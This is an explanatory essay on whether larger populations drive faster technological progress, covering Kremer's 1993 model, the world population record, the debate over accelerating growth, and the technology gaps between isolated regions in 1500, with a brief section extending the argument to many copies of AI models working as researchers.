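# Population size, cumulative culture and technological gaps between societies

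## How the number of people could affect technology

For most of the last ten thousand years, the peoples of Eurasia, the Americas and Australia had almost no contact with one another. When European ships ended that isolation, from 1492 onwards, the societies that met had very unequal technology. The Europeans had iron, gunpowder and ocean-going ships. The Aztecs and the Incas had cities and intensive farming but no iron, and most Aboriginal Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Scholars have proposed many causes, including geography, the supply of animals that could be domesticated, political institutions and population size. Eurasia had far more people than the Americas, and the Americas had far more than Australia. If each person has a small chance of inventing something, and inventions spread and accumulate, a larger population should develop technology faster.

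Economists and anthropologists have studied this idea mostly separately. Economists such as Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), ask how fast a population of a given size adds to its technology. Anthropologists who study cultural evolution (how skills and beliefs change as people copy one another) also ask how a population keeps the technology it has.

### Terms

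A *technological gap* is a difference in the techniques that two societies can use. It can be measured by level or by the number of years the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If one society harvests two tonnes of grain and its neighbour harvests one from the same area of land with the same labour, the leader is ahead by a factor of two in level. The gap in years depends on how fast the follower improves. Doubling its harvest would take about 700 years at 0.1 per cent a year, but 35 years at 2 per cent.

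An idea is *nonrival*, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. A plough is rival because two farmers can't use it in different fields at the same time, but they can both use its design. Most of the economic argument depends on this property. A society with ten times as many people and ten times as many bakers has no more bread per person, but each person can use the ideas of ten times as many inventors. Kremer, following the economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer, points out that a new technique costs the same to invent however many people will use it.

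*Cumulative culture* is knowledge that people have built up over generations, beyond what any one of them could invent alone. To make a good hunting bow and its arrows, for example, somebody had to find the right wood and learn to season it, and others had to work out the string, glue, feathers and arrowhead. Even a clever person working alone would not discover all of this in a lifetime.

A group's *census population* is the number of people in it, and its *effective population* is the number of people who learn from one another. If 10,000 people are split equally among twenty valleys on an island, and nobody travels between valleys, the census population is 10,000 and each valley's effective population is 500. The effective population can also be larger than the census population. Kremer compares Belgium with Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). Belgium has fewer people, but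 it has access to technologies invented by at least as many people, because Belgians use what the rest of the world invents.

### Three ways in which numbers may help

The simplest reason population size might affect technology is that a larger population contains more people who have ideas. The English economist William Petty wrote in 1682 that "one ingenious curious man may rather be found among 4 million than 400 persons", a line that Julian Simon (1980), in *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size*, took as the start of this tradition. Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, put illustrative numbers on the idea. He supposed that 0.05 per cent of any population are geniuses and that larger percentages have lesser gifts. A country of one million would then have 500 geniuses, and a country of 100 million would have 50,000. Kuznets made the argument conditional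 on the additional people getting as much schooling and equipment as the existing ones, since otherwise a larger share of the gifted would never develop their gifts.

The demographer Ansley Coale thought that history refuted the argument. In a 1971 letter, which Simon prints, he pointed to classical Athens, with its few thousand educated people, and to Renaissance Florence, which had no more inhabitants than Trenton, New Jersey. These cases show that a small community can achieve a great deal, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that numbers help on average. Coale picked two of the most brilliant towns from a very large number, most of which produced nothing comparable. He also counted only the people inside the city. Florentine bankers and scholars learned from people all over Europe and the Mediterranean, so the effective population was much larger than the city's.

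A larger population may also protect a society from losing technology. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, argue that small populations tend to lose complex technology because the few people who know a craft may die early or pass it on incompletely. They call this the Tasmanian effect, after Tasmania, whose history archaeologists still dispute. Suppose, for illustration, that each master canoe-builder has a 10 per cent chance of dying without having trained a successor. A band with a single master then has a 10 per cent chance of losing the craft in each generation, and about a 65 per cent chance of losing it within ten. If a band always has three masters, and their chances are independent, the risk falls to 0.1 per cent per generation and about 1 per cent over ten. A few extra practitioners therefore make a very large difference when a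 craft has only a few, but once it has hundreds, hundreds more add almost no protection against this kind of bad luck.

A larger population may also help because new ideas are often combinations of old ones, and more people bring more ideas to combine. Kuznets therefore argued that each additional contributor to knowledge would yield more than the last. Chemistry helps physics and both help physiology, so a larger group can cover all the related fields. He also thought that creative work thrives on close contact with other creative people, which is why so much of it has happened in large cities. The anthropologists Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich later used the term *collective brain* for a population whose members invent by learning from one another and recombining what they learn.

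Simon built a small model of recombination. Technology starts as a stock of m elements, and a new idea is a pair of them, which gives m(m − 1) possible ideas (he counts each pair in both orders). In each period, every worker discovers one pair at random. A discovered pair leaves the pool of undiscovered ideas but becomes a new element that later workers can combine with the others. With ten elements and nine workers, the pool holds 90 pairs, each worker has about a 10 per cent chance of duplicating a colleague, and together they find about eight new ideas. In the next period there are eighteen elements, the pool has grown to about 300 pairs, and the chance of duplication has dropped to about 3 per cent. Simon concluded that additional people bring increasing returns until duplication becomes negligible, and constant returns after that, when every worker produces one new idea per period.

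Most combinations are worthless, and researchers don't choose among them at random. Simon conceded that the returns to additional researchers would fall sharply if everyone could spot the most valuable open problem and had the same skills, the same interests and a fair chance of solving it. He replied that people disagree about which problems are promising, and that great discoveries do not seem to be duplicated more often than they used to be. The last great case he knew of was Newton and Leibniz with the calculus. This is thin evidence, and he overlooked Darwin and Wallace, who arrived separately at natural selection in the 1850s. Elsewhere in the same paper, he lists recent duplicates in finance and marketing. The model also permanently fixes each worker's capacity at one idea per period, so it cannot be used to test whether ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

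### Crowding as a different cause

This differs from a better-known theory about population and technology. Boserup (1965), in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, argued that improvements in farming come from within farming communities, which take up better methods when pressure on the land forces them to. While land is plentiful, farmers can clear a plot, crop it for a year or two and leave it fallow for twenty. When there are too many people for that, farmers shorten the fallow and then have to weed, manure and plough, which is more work.

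Boserup's mechanism depends on population density, whereas the three mechanisms above depend on total population. Suppose two isolated islands have the same population density, but one is ten times larger. Density gives no reason to expect their technology to differ, but if total population matters, people on the larger island should invent more and forget less.

Kremer objects to Boserup's account because incomes and the rate of technological change rose together over most of history. If need drove innovation, people should have put less effort into new techniques as they grew richer. This is evidence against crowding as the main cause over the long run, though crowding could still matter in particular places. Single cases rarely settle the question. In *Induced intensification*, Turner and Ali (1996) studied Bangladesh, where agricultural growth helped to avert major famine but chronic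 malnutrition persisted. They found that its recent history could be interpreted in either Boserup's terms or those of Malthus, who argued that population presses against the limits of the food supply.

### The idea production equation

Economists put the relation between researchers and new technology into one line:

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time. L is the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is their productivity. The exponents λ (lambda) and φ (phi) control how strongly the number of researchers and the existing technology affect dA/dt. Kremer adapts the equation from the economist Charles Jones and uses the whole population for L, since for most of history anybody might have been an inventor.

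λ measures how far output rises when researchers work in parallel. Suppose 100 researchers make 10 inventions a year, and another 100 join them. If λ is 1, the 200 make 20. If λ is 0.5, they make about 14, and it would take 400 researchers to reach 20. Duplicated work lowers λ, and the kind of contact and specialisation that Kuznets had in mind raises it, possibly above 1.

φ measures how existing technology affects further invention. Keep the number of researchers fixed, and say that they add 2 points a year when technology stands at 100, which is 2 per cent growth. What happens when technology has reached 200? If φ is 1, they now add 4 points a year and growth is still 2 per cent. If φ is 0.5, they add about 2.8 points, and growth has fallen to 1.4 per cent. To get it back to 2 per cent with λ at 1, the society would need 41 per cent more researchers, and it would need another 41 per cent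 at the next doubling. Recombination pushes φ up, because a larger stock gives more to work with. The exhaustion of easy ideas pushes it down.

The equation has no term for forgetting, so A always rises if there is at least one researcher. The canoe-builders' problem therefore needs a different kind of model, which the anthropologists supplied.

The term θ also covers many influences. The obvious objection to any theory of this sort is that China and India, despite their enormous populations, did not lead the world in technology in recent centuries. Simon addressed it in *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter of his book *The Ultimate Resource 2*. He answered that poor countries can educate fewer of their people. To explain why they stayed poor, he followed David Hume in arguing that Europe's rival states checked one another's power and left inventors freer than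 a single empire did. In the equation, schooling and freedom both raise θ. This answer is reasonable, but if θ may take whatever value makes the equation fit, no country can ever count as evidence against the theory. Kremer responds that institutions vary from place to place and may dominate any comparison between countries, but that if they vary independently of population, the effect of population size should still show over long stretches of time and among societies that had no contact.

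### From Kuznets to Lee

Kuznets presented his argument as speculation. He thought the literature of the 1950s dwelt on the dangers of population growth, and he wanted to balance it. He also noted that knowledge crosses borders, so other countries share the benefit of one country's inventors. The argument had little success at first. According to Simon, even Milton Friedman, who commented on the paper in 1960, did not accept it, and growth theorists either left technical progress out of their models or assumed that it proceeded at a fixed rate regardless of population.

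Simon made the case at length in books published in 1977 and 1981, arguing against the then-common fear of overpopulation. His mature view, set out in *The Ultimate Resource 2*, gave equal weight to politics. Simon held that more trained people remove obstacles faster, provided that they have the economic freedom and security to use their talents. Critics could still answer that more people must share the same land and minerals. Eden and Kuruc weigh the two effects in one model in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*. However, they study income per person, and a society can have more advanced technology than its neighbour without being richer per person.

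In a *Malthusian* economy, better technology eventually increases the population but leaves income per person unchanged. According to Kremer, Ronald Lee's 1988 model combined this with Boserup's mechanism, in which crowding forces people to improve their technology. Each improvement lets the population grow, the larger population forces further improvements, and growth accelerates. Kremer kept this loop but replaced crowding with the number of potential inventors, and used it to explain why world population grew faster and faster until the twentieth century.

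### The inference to AI

None of these papers is about artificial intelligence, but their argument extends easily to it. A developer that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once, each called an *AI instance*. If instances can do research, a company or country that runs millions of them might in effect gain millions of researchers within a few years, and might then open a technological gap faster than any society in history. This inference depends on four premises.

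1. Numbers drive invention. A larger effective population of researchers produces new technology faster, today as well as in prehistory.
2. AI instances count as numbers. Running another million copies of a model adds to L in roughly the way that another million human researchers would.
3. Nothing else becomes the bottleneck. Experiments, materials, factories and the time that physical processes take do not hold progress to its old pace once researchers are plentiful.
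4. Others cannot quickly copy the lead. Ideas are nonrival, so a rival who learns of a technique may be able to use it too. For the gap to last, the leader has to find new techniques faster than its rivals can take them over.

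## Kremer's model of population and invention

If Kremer was right about the feedback between technology and the number of inventors, population should have grown faster the larger it already was. He checked this against estimates of world population going back a million years.

### The simple model

Output depends on technology, people and land. Kremer treats the amount of land as fixed, which leaves

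Y = A P^η

where Y is total output, P is population and η (eta) is labour's exponent, about 2/3. Since η is below 1, each additional farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/P, which equals A/P^(1−η). If the population grows eightfold and technology stays the same, income per person halves.

The Malthusian part of the model is an assumption about births and deaths. At some income per person, ȳ, births just balance deaths. When people earn more than that, the population grows, and when they earn less, it shrinks. This income can be above bare subsistence, and it can differ between countries where people want different numbers of children. In the simple version of the model the population adjusts at once, so income is always ȳ and

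P = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−η))

With η at 2/3, the exponent is 3, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually raises the population by about 3 per cent. Suppose that 1,000 people on an island learn a technique that doubles A. At first they are twice as rich, and more of their children survive. The population then grows until it reaches 8,000, when people are as poor as they were before they learned the technique.

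Kremer also assumes that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are, and that each invention improves technology by a certain percentage:

(dA/dt)/A = θP

This is the idea production equation with λ and φ both equal to 1. Because population grows 1/(1−η) times as fast as technology,

(dP/dt)/P = [θ/(1−η)] P

A world with twice as many people has twice as many inventors. Its technology therefore improves at twice the percentage rate, and so its population also grows at twice the percentage rate.

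Growth of this kind is *hyperbolic*. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, whereas an exponentially growing population always takes the same time to double. Kremer's main estimate, from the data described below, is that the annual growth rate rises by about 0.52 percentage points for every billion people. At that rate, the population takes about 95 years to go from one billion to two, 48 years to reach four, 24 to reach eight and 12 to reach sixteen. The infinitely many later doublings all fit into the next 12 years, so the curve reaches infinity about 190 years after the first billion. No real population can do this, so the equation has to fail somewhere, and Kremer explains how in a fuller version of the model.

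### Weaker assumptions about research

To account for the low research output of China and India, Kremer suggests that people invent less when they are poor. Crowding then adds potential inventors but makes each of them poorer and less likely to invent. With η at 2/3, additional people would reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. If the model includes capital as well as land and labour, this threshold can rise to the seventh power of income. A crowded country can therefore in principle invent less than a sparsely populated one, but only if income has a very strong effect on invention.

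This complication does not change the long-run prediction. In the model, improved technology makes the population grow until income returns to ȳ. A later century therefore has more people than an earlier one, and they are equally productive at research.

Kremer then drops the assumption that λ and φ equal 1. The general idea production equation, divided by A, is

(dA/dt)/A = θ P^λ A^(φ−1)

In a Malthusian economy A is proportional to P^(1−η), so P can replace A on the right-hand side. The growth rate of population is then proportional to

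P^(λ − (1−η)(1−φ))

If λ and φ are both 1, the exponent is 1 and the model reduces to the simple one. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, each inventor adds a constant amount to technology rather than a constant percentage, and the exponent is 2/3. Each doubling of the population then raises its growth rate by 59 per cent instead of 100, but growth still accelerates towards infinity.

Growth accelerates whenever this exponent is above zero. With λ at 1 and η at 2/3, that is true for any φ above −2, so growth can accelerate even if ideas become much harder to find. At −2, each time technology doubles, an inventor adds only a quarter as much to it as before. But the population also grows eightfold, which keeps the percentage growth rate of technology constant. Acceleration in this model therefore comes mainly from the effect of technology on population.

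The population record cannot be used to estimate λ and φ separately, because only the combination λ − (1−η)(1−φ) affects it. The record could even be explained without people having any role in invention. If λ were 0 and φ were 4, technology would accelerate its own growth, and population would follow the same hyperbolic path. Kremer rules this out with modern data. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, so with φ at 4 its growth rate would have risen eightfold, but it did not. He concludes that φ is at most 1. Since the combination has historically been close to 1, λ must then be at least about 1.

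To get actual values, Kremer adds a condition from the modern economy, in which births no longer follow income in the Malthusian way. Suppose that population grows at a steady rate n. If φ is below 1, technology settles at a growth rate of λn/(1−φ), because the additional researchers must exactly offset the rising difficulty of research. Kremer puts technology growth at 2 per cent a year and population growth at 1 per cent in the leading economies. The two conditions are

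λ − (1/3)(1−φ) = 1

λ/(1−φ) = 2

The second gives λ = 2(1−φ). Putting this into the first gives (5/3)(1−φ) = 1, so φ is 2/5 and λ is 6/5. These values mean that ideas get harder to find, but twice as many researchers working in parallel produce about 2.3 times as much.

These values depend heavily on the inputs. If technology had grown at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the same calculation would give φ = −0.5 and λ = 1.5. Kremer also uses the growth of the whole population. The number of professional researchers has grown much faster, so modern estimates of φ are usually lower.

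### Why population growth slowed down

In the simple model, people are never richer than their ancestors, which is false for the last two centuries. Kremer fixes this by limiting how fast population can grow. Births respond to income, but a woman can have only a certain number of children.

To keep income per person constant with η at 2/3, population must grow three times as fast as technology. When technology improved by 0.01 per cent a year, population growth of 0.03 per cent was enough. At 0.5 per cent a year, population would have to grow at 1.5 per cent, and people have to be better off than before to raise that many children, so income rises slowly as technology accelerates. At 2 per cent a year, population would have to grow at 6 per cent, far faster than the world has ever seen, so income rises quickly.

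Kremer adds that rich people have fewer children. Higher wages make a parent's time more expensive, children need more education, and women earn more relative to men. Once income passes a certain level, population growth therefore peaks and starts to fall, while technology can keep improving. After this change to small families, called the demographic transition, better technology no longer leads to more people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the transition to explain why world output accelerated for 10,000 years but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years.

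### The record of world population

Kremer divided the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the average growth rate in each with the population at its start. He took the figures up to 10,000 BC from the ecologist Edward Deevey, those up to 1900 from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and most later ones from the United Nations. His fitted line is

growth in per cent a year = −0.002 + 0.524 × population in billions

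Population size accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth (R² = 0.92). The coefficient is about twenty times its standard error of 0.026. The constant is practically zero, as it should be if growth is proportional to population. If technology had improved independently of population, the coefficient should have been zero and the constant positive.

Kremer repeated the test on parts of the series and on three other sets of estimates, by Deevey, Colin Clark and John Durand.

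| Data | Periods | Coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main series, from one million BC | 37 | 0.524 | 0.92 |
| Main series, after 200 BC | 27 | 0.537 | 0.91 |
| Main series, evenly spaced periods | 11 | 1.11 | 0.85 |
| Deevey | 10 | 0.522 | 0.98 |
| Clark | 18 | 0.497 | 0.82 |
| Durand | 5 | 0.816 | 0.98 |

The evenly spaced periods last about 200 years each. Kremer expected a higher coefficient for them, since the population at the start of such a long period is well below the population that produces the growth later in it. He also found positive coefficients for Europe, China and India separately, but these add little evidence because the regions learned from one another, and each region's population is mostly a proxy for their combined population.

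When Kremer estimated the exponent on population instead of fixing it at 1, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960. He warned that the data do not determine the exponent closely.

The line has broken down in recent decades. World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an analysis for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026* gives the present population as about 8.3 billion.

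| Year | Population (billions) | Growth on Kremer's line (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 4.3 | about 1 (in 2020) |

Population growth was above the line in 1960, below it by 1980, and is now at most about a quarter of what the line implies. In 1993 Kremer could not establish the break statistically because only the last two periods showed it, but he thought it was real and correctly attributed it to higher incomes rather than war or disease.

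Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, whom Kremer describes as electrical engineers, published a similar curve before he did, in *Science* in 1960. They had no economic model, but their reasoning was similar. They argued that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population might overcome more of the obstacles to its own growth. They fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. It is close to 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, when the predicted population becomes infinite. They set the exact date, presumably as a joke, at Friday 13 November 2026.

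The curve matched the actual population well for three decades. It gives about 5 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the 2026 date, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it began to fall behind around 1993. After that the curve failed, giving more than 26 billion people for 2020. According to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026), the United Nations now expects the population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline.

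This failure counts against using the curve as a forecast, but not against Kremer's explanation of the earlier acceleration, because in his model population growth falls once people are rich enough. That explanation depends on whether growth accelerated with population before then.

### Guesswork in the early figures

McEvedy and Jones relied on archaeology and anthropology to estimate populations before 200 BC, though they had Roman and Chinese censuses for some later periods. In a passage Roodman quotes, they defend their early estimates but jokingly concede that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

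The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel tried to trace Kremer's figures to their source in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, the figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades before. He found very little support for the claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began, and concluded that we know little about growth rates before modern times.

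Kremer had anticipated some of this, and pointed out that random errors in the population estimates would work against his theory. If a population grew from 100 to 110 but historians put the starting figure at 90, the population looks smaller than it was, and its growth looks like 22 per cent instead of 10. Such errors make small populations appear to grow fast, which is the opposite of what he found.

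Errors that historians share are a more serious problem. If the people who guessed the early figures already believed in accelerating growth, Kremer would only have rediscovered their belief. He considered this too, but McEvedy and Jones seemed to him to assume that great inventions, such as farming, each let the population rise and then level off. Where they had filled gaps by assuming constant percentage growth, this too would have favoured the theory he was arguing against. This is a fair answer for the atlas, but the early figures are still guesses, and the agreement between the four data sets doesn't help much if their compilers drew on the same few guesses.

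Kremer also argued that the errors in the early growth rates are tiny in absolute terms. An estimate for 300,000 BC may be several times too high or too low, but growth was so close to zero then that the error in percentage points hardly matters. He thought the figure for 1600 to 1650 was probably off by more percentage points than the figure for 300,000 to 25,000 BC.

Growth in the distant past was near zero on any estimate, which protects the test from errors in the early data but weakens it just as much. The early periods together show only that small populations grew very slowly, not whether growth rose in proportion to population along the way. Of the 37 periods, 27 begin with fewer than a billion people. The other ten all begin in 1850 or later, and they largely determine the slope of the line. When Kremer gave more weight to the longer periods, most of which are early, the coefficient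 hardly changed, at 0.504, but the R² fell from 0.92 to 0.62.

Kremer tested whether the relation existed before the industrial revolution by starting with the earliest periods and adding later ones. In the unweighted version, population is a significant predictor by 4000 BC and stays so until the Roman Empire begins to decline. After that, its significance is intermittent, interrupted by the Mongol conquests, the Black Death and the disasters of the early seventeenth century. In the weighted version, it is always significant after 4000 BC. His figures show population growing by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073 per cent a year from then until 1600.

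Garfinkel got a different result with another test, which used only data up to 1700 to estimate the exponent relating the population growth rate to population size. Kremer's simple model requires an exponent of 1, and exponential growth requires 0. Garfinkel could not exclude values between about −0.2 and 0.5. These data are therefore hard to reconcile with strict proportionality, but they are compatible with a milder acceleration or with none.

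In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that this method is too sensitive to noise, and that it is better to compare two long periods. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, then at the same rate it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years. By Kremer's figures, it grew about 42-fold, from 4 million to 170 million, so growth must have been much slower in the earlier period.

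But Christiano accepted that this comparison depends on the estimate for AD 1. If the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate implies about a 100-fold increase over the previous 10,000 years, which is fairly close to 42. An error of that size is entirely possible. He provisionally agreed with Garfinkel that the data are too poor to show whether growth accelerated between the start of farming and 1500.

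### One curve or several jumps

Growth was faster in 1950 than in 1500, and faster in 1500 than among Ice Age hunters, but what happened in between is open to dispute. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the history of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. In his account, each period's growth rate was about a hundred times that of the one before, and output rose by a factor of a few hundred before the next period began.

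If Hanson is right, growth sped up at the transitions between periods because something other than population size changed, and population size did not steadily push up the growth rate within each period. Garfinkel thinks this account is at least as plausible as Kremer's, because the sources of growth seem to have differed so much between periods. Foragers could not accumulate much capital, and their numbers probably depended mostly on climate and human evolution. Farmers cleared land, bred animals and spread better crops. Industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research. Kremer's model also requires invention to have been the main source of growth in farming societies, which Garfinkel doubts. Even the rise in population after 1500, which looks like the start of the modern acceleration, may owe a lot to the potatoes and maize that Europeans brought back from the Americas.

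Christiano found the case for a jump convincing only for the beginning of farming, when a new way of getting food grew alongside the old one and eventually overtook it, which could produce a fairly sudden change in the overall growth rate. He thought historians had too many explanations for the industrial revolution, and that a long list of causes does not explain why they would all have changed together. He also objected that three exponentials fit the years since 1500 badly, although those years have the best data, and that a model with more adjustable parameters should have to fit better than a smooth curve to be equally credible. Kremer had made a related complaint in 1993, writing that economic models with a sudden take-off treat almost all of history as stagnation, although it includes the invention of the wheel, the plough and the compass.

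Roodman tried to settle the matter statistically, using gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, growth depends on the size of the economy and on random shocks, so a plague or a run of good inventions affects everything that follows. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Roodman put the exponent at about 0.55, well below Kremer's 1 but still high enough for the curve to reach infinity. The model's median date for this is 2047, with a range of 16 years either way.

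Roodman tested whether the industrial revolution was an ordinary fluctuation by fitting the model to the data up to 1700 and simulating many possible continuations. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of them. When he repeated the exercise with later starting points, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while the values since 1990 were all low. Three consecutive results as high as those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are unlikely to be chance. Roodman concluded that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern and that growth may well have accelerated in episodes.

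His series is not independent evidence for the early period, because most people before 1800 lived near subsistence and estimates of world output are mostly estimates of population multiplied by a fixed income. The starting value for 10,000 BC is four million people at 400 dollars each. The date of 2047 has a different weakness. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that, if each new idea takes more effort than the last, growth accelerates only as long as more output leads to more people. That stopped being true with the demographic transition, so a curve fitted mostly to earlier centuries will predict too much growth afterwards.

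Roodman's comment also points out that Garfinkel's evidence is mostly against an exponent of 1, while any exponent above zero means that larger populations grow faster. Kremer's estimates of λ and φ, however, depend on the exact value. If the historical exponent is 0.5 and everything else in his calculation stays the same, λ falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and φ rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise output by only about 50 per cent. The world population record therefore cannot show that researchers working in parallel bring increasing returns, even if one accepts the rest of the model.

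A further limit, which better data would not remove, is that the world has only one history, in which many things besides population changed at an increasing rate, including writing, trade and the size of states. Kremer found that the calendar year has almost no power to explain population growth, since growth did not rise steadily with time. But he admitted that a suitably chosen exponential function of the year could replace population in his regression. He replied that few economic variables are known to have followed such a path, and that theory gives a reason to expect an effect of population. Separating the effect of population from that of time requires several societies that differed in size and had no contact with one another. Kremer found them in the lands that rising seas cut off at the end of the Ice Age.

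## Isolated regions in 1500 and what population leaves unexplained

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. For most of the next 11,500 years, the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the mainland, had almost no contact with one another. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. He assumes that all five regions started with similar technology and that each region's population was proportional to its land area. If more people make more inventions, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology.

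In 1500, larger isolated regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas and then Australia. The Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools than mainland Australians, for reasons that archaeologists dispute. The population of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it.

| Region | Land (km²) | People in 1500 | People per km² |
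|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83,980,000 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38,430,000 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7,690,000 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

In a Malthusian economy, better techniques eventually lead to more people living on the same land, so population density reflects the level of technology. The population estimate for the Americas is at the low end of a wide range, but they would have needed about 186 million people to match the Old World's density. Tasmania is harder to rank because its range of density estimates includes Australia's figure. Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has a favourable climate, so Tasmania probably had fewer people than Australia relative to the quality of its land.

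Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to size, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in the same order by technology as by land area, since four regions can be ranked in 24 ways. Adding Flinders Island as a fifth region lowers the chance to 1 in 120. These odds make coincidence an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out other causes that vary with land area.

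Kremer adds Britain and Japan, whose isolation was less complete. The sea separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BC, and Britain fell behind until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. He says Japan also lagged until immigrants arrived from Asia, but Japan is a poor example because its foragers made some of the oldest pottery in the world.

### Predicting density from land area

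Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves. In his simple model, a population's growth rate is k times its size, where k stands for θ/(1−η). Starting from a population P₀, this gives 1/P = 1/P₀ − kt after t years. Dividing populations by land area T turns it into an equation for density:

d = 1/(1/d₀ − kTt)

For the starting density d₀, he uses the estimated world average in 10,000 BC, 0.030729 people per km², and sets t to 11,500 years. He chooses k so that the predicted density for the Old World matches its actual density of 4.85 people per km². This gives a k of about 0.03348 per billion people, so a population of one billion would grow by about 3.35 per cent a year. He then uses the same k to predict the densities of the other regions.

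| Region | Predicted people per km² | Estimated people per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 4.85 (by choice of k) | 4.85 |
| Americas | 0.056 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.031 | 0.018–0.074 |

The model gets the general pattern right. Additional land has little effect on population density in a small region but a great effect in a large one. Australia has over 100 times as much land as Tasmania and about the same density, whereas the Old World has eleven times as much land as Australia and more than 150 times its density.

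The model fits the Americas poorly, predicting about 2.2 million people instead of 14 million. To reach 14 million, k would have to be twice as high there as in the Old World. The technological gap between the two hemispheres was therefore much smaller than the model predicts from their population sizes.

The match for the Old World does not support the model, because k was chosen to produce it, and a tiny change in k would have produced almost any other density. With the fitted k, the two terms in the denominator are 32.54 and 32.34, and the predicted density depends on the small difference between them. If k is 1 per cent lower, the second term falls to 32.01 and the density in 1500 is only about 1.9. If k is 1 per cent higher, the second term exceeds the first and the predicted population becomes infinite around 1459. Even with the fitted value, it becomes infinite around 1573. Changing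 k by 1 per cent barely alters the prediction for the Americas, so a small adjustment cannot correct it.

The fitted k is also about six times the slope that Kremer found in the world population record, which was 0.52 percentage points of growth per billion people. With that slope, the Old World's density would have risen only from 0.031 to 0.036 in 11,500 years. Kremer's line fits modern growth well, but it greatly underestimates how fast the small populations of early farmers grew.

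Kremer attributes part of these errors to the inputs. Some scholars put the world's population in 10,000 BC at 10 million instead of 4 million. Using that estimate, and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region because so little technology crossed the Sahara, raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2. With 10 million people and the whole world as one unit, the required k falls to 0.85 percentage points per billion. Both changes are reasonable, but he made them after seeing the errors. The prediction more than triples under these changes, which makes it a weak test, so the ranking of the regions is better evidence than the calibration.

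### What else comes with more land

The comparison has only four or five cases, and the regions differed in much besides population. Jared Diamond has argued that the Old World had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, so farming began earlier there and could feed people who did not grow food, such as scribes, craftsmen and soldiers. A large landmass is likely to contain more useful species. Ideas may also have travelled more easily within Eurasia than between Mexico and the Andes, whereas the model assumes that they spread instantly within each region. Disease complicates the measurement, because epidemics can keep population density low even where technology is good.

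In the equation, k and T appear only as a product, so doubling people's inventiveness has the same effect as doubling the land. The Old World had only 2.2 times as much land as the Americas, so a roughly twofold advantage from crops, animals or contact could have produced the same gap between two regions of equal size. Australia had an eleventh of the Old World's land and Tasmania less than a thousandth, so other causes would have to be much stronger to account for their technological position.

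Some of these causes would also have increased population. Wheat and cattle feed more people, and more people may then invent more. In that case Diamond's and Kremer's explanations describe parts of the same process, and comparing the five regions cannot show how much each part contributed.

Kremer concedes that factors other than population might explain the ranking. He replies that economic theory already implied that population size has an effect, and that it is remarkable for so simple a model to fit so much of the record. This is a good answer to explanations invented afterwards to fit these five cases. It is less convincing against Diamond's explanation, which also follows from a general mechanism and can be tested on many more countries.

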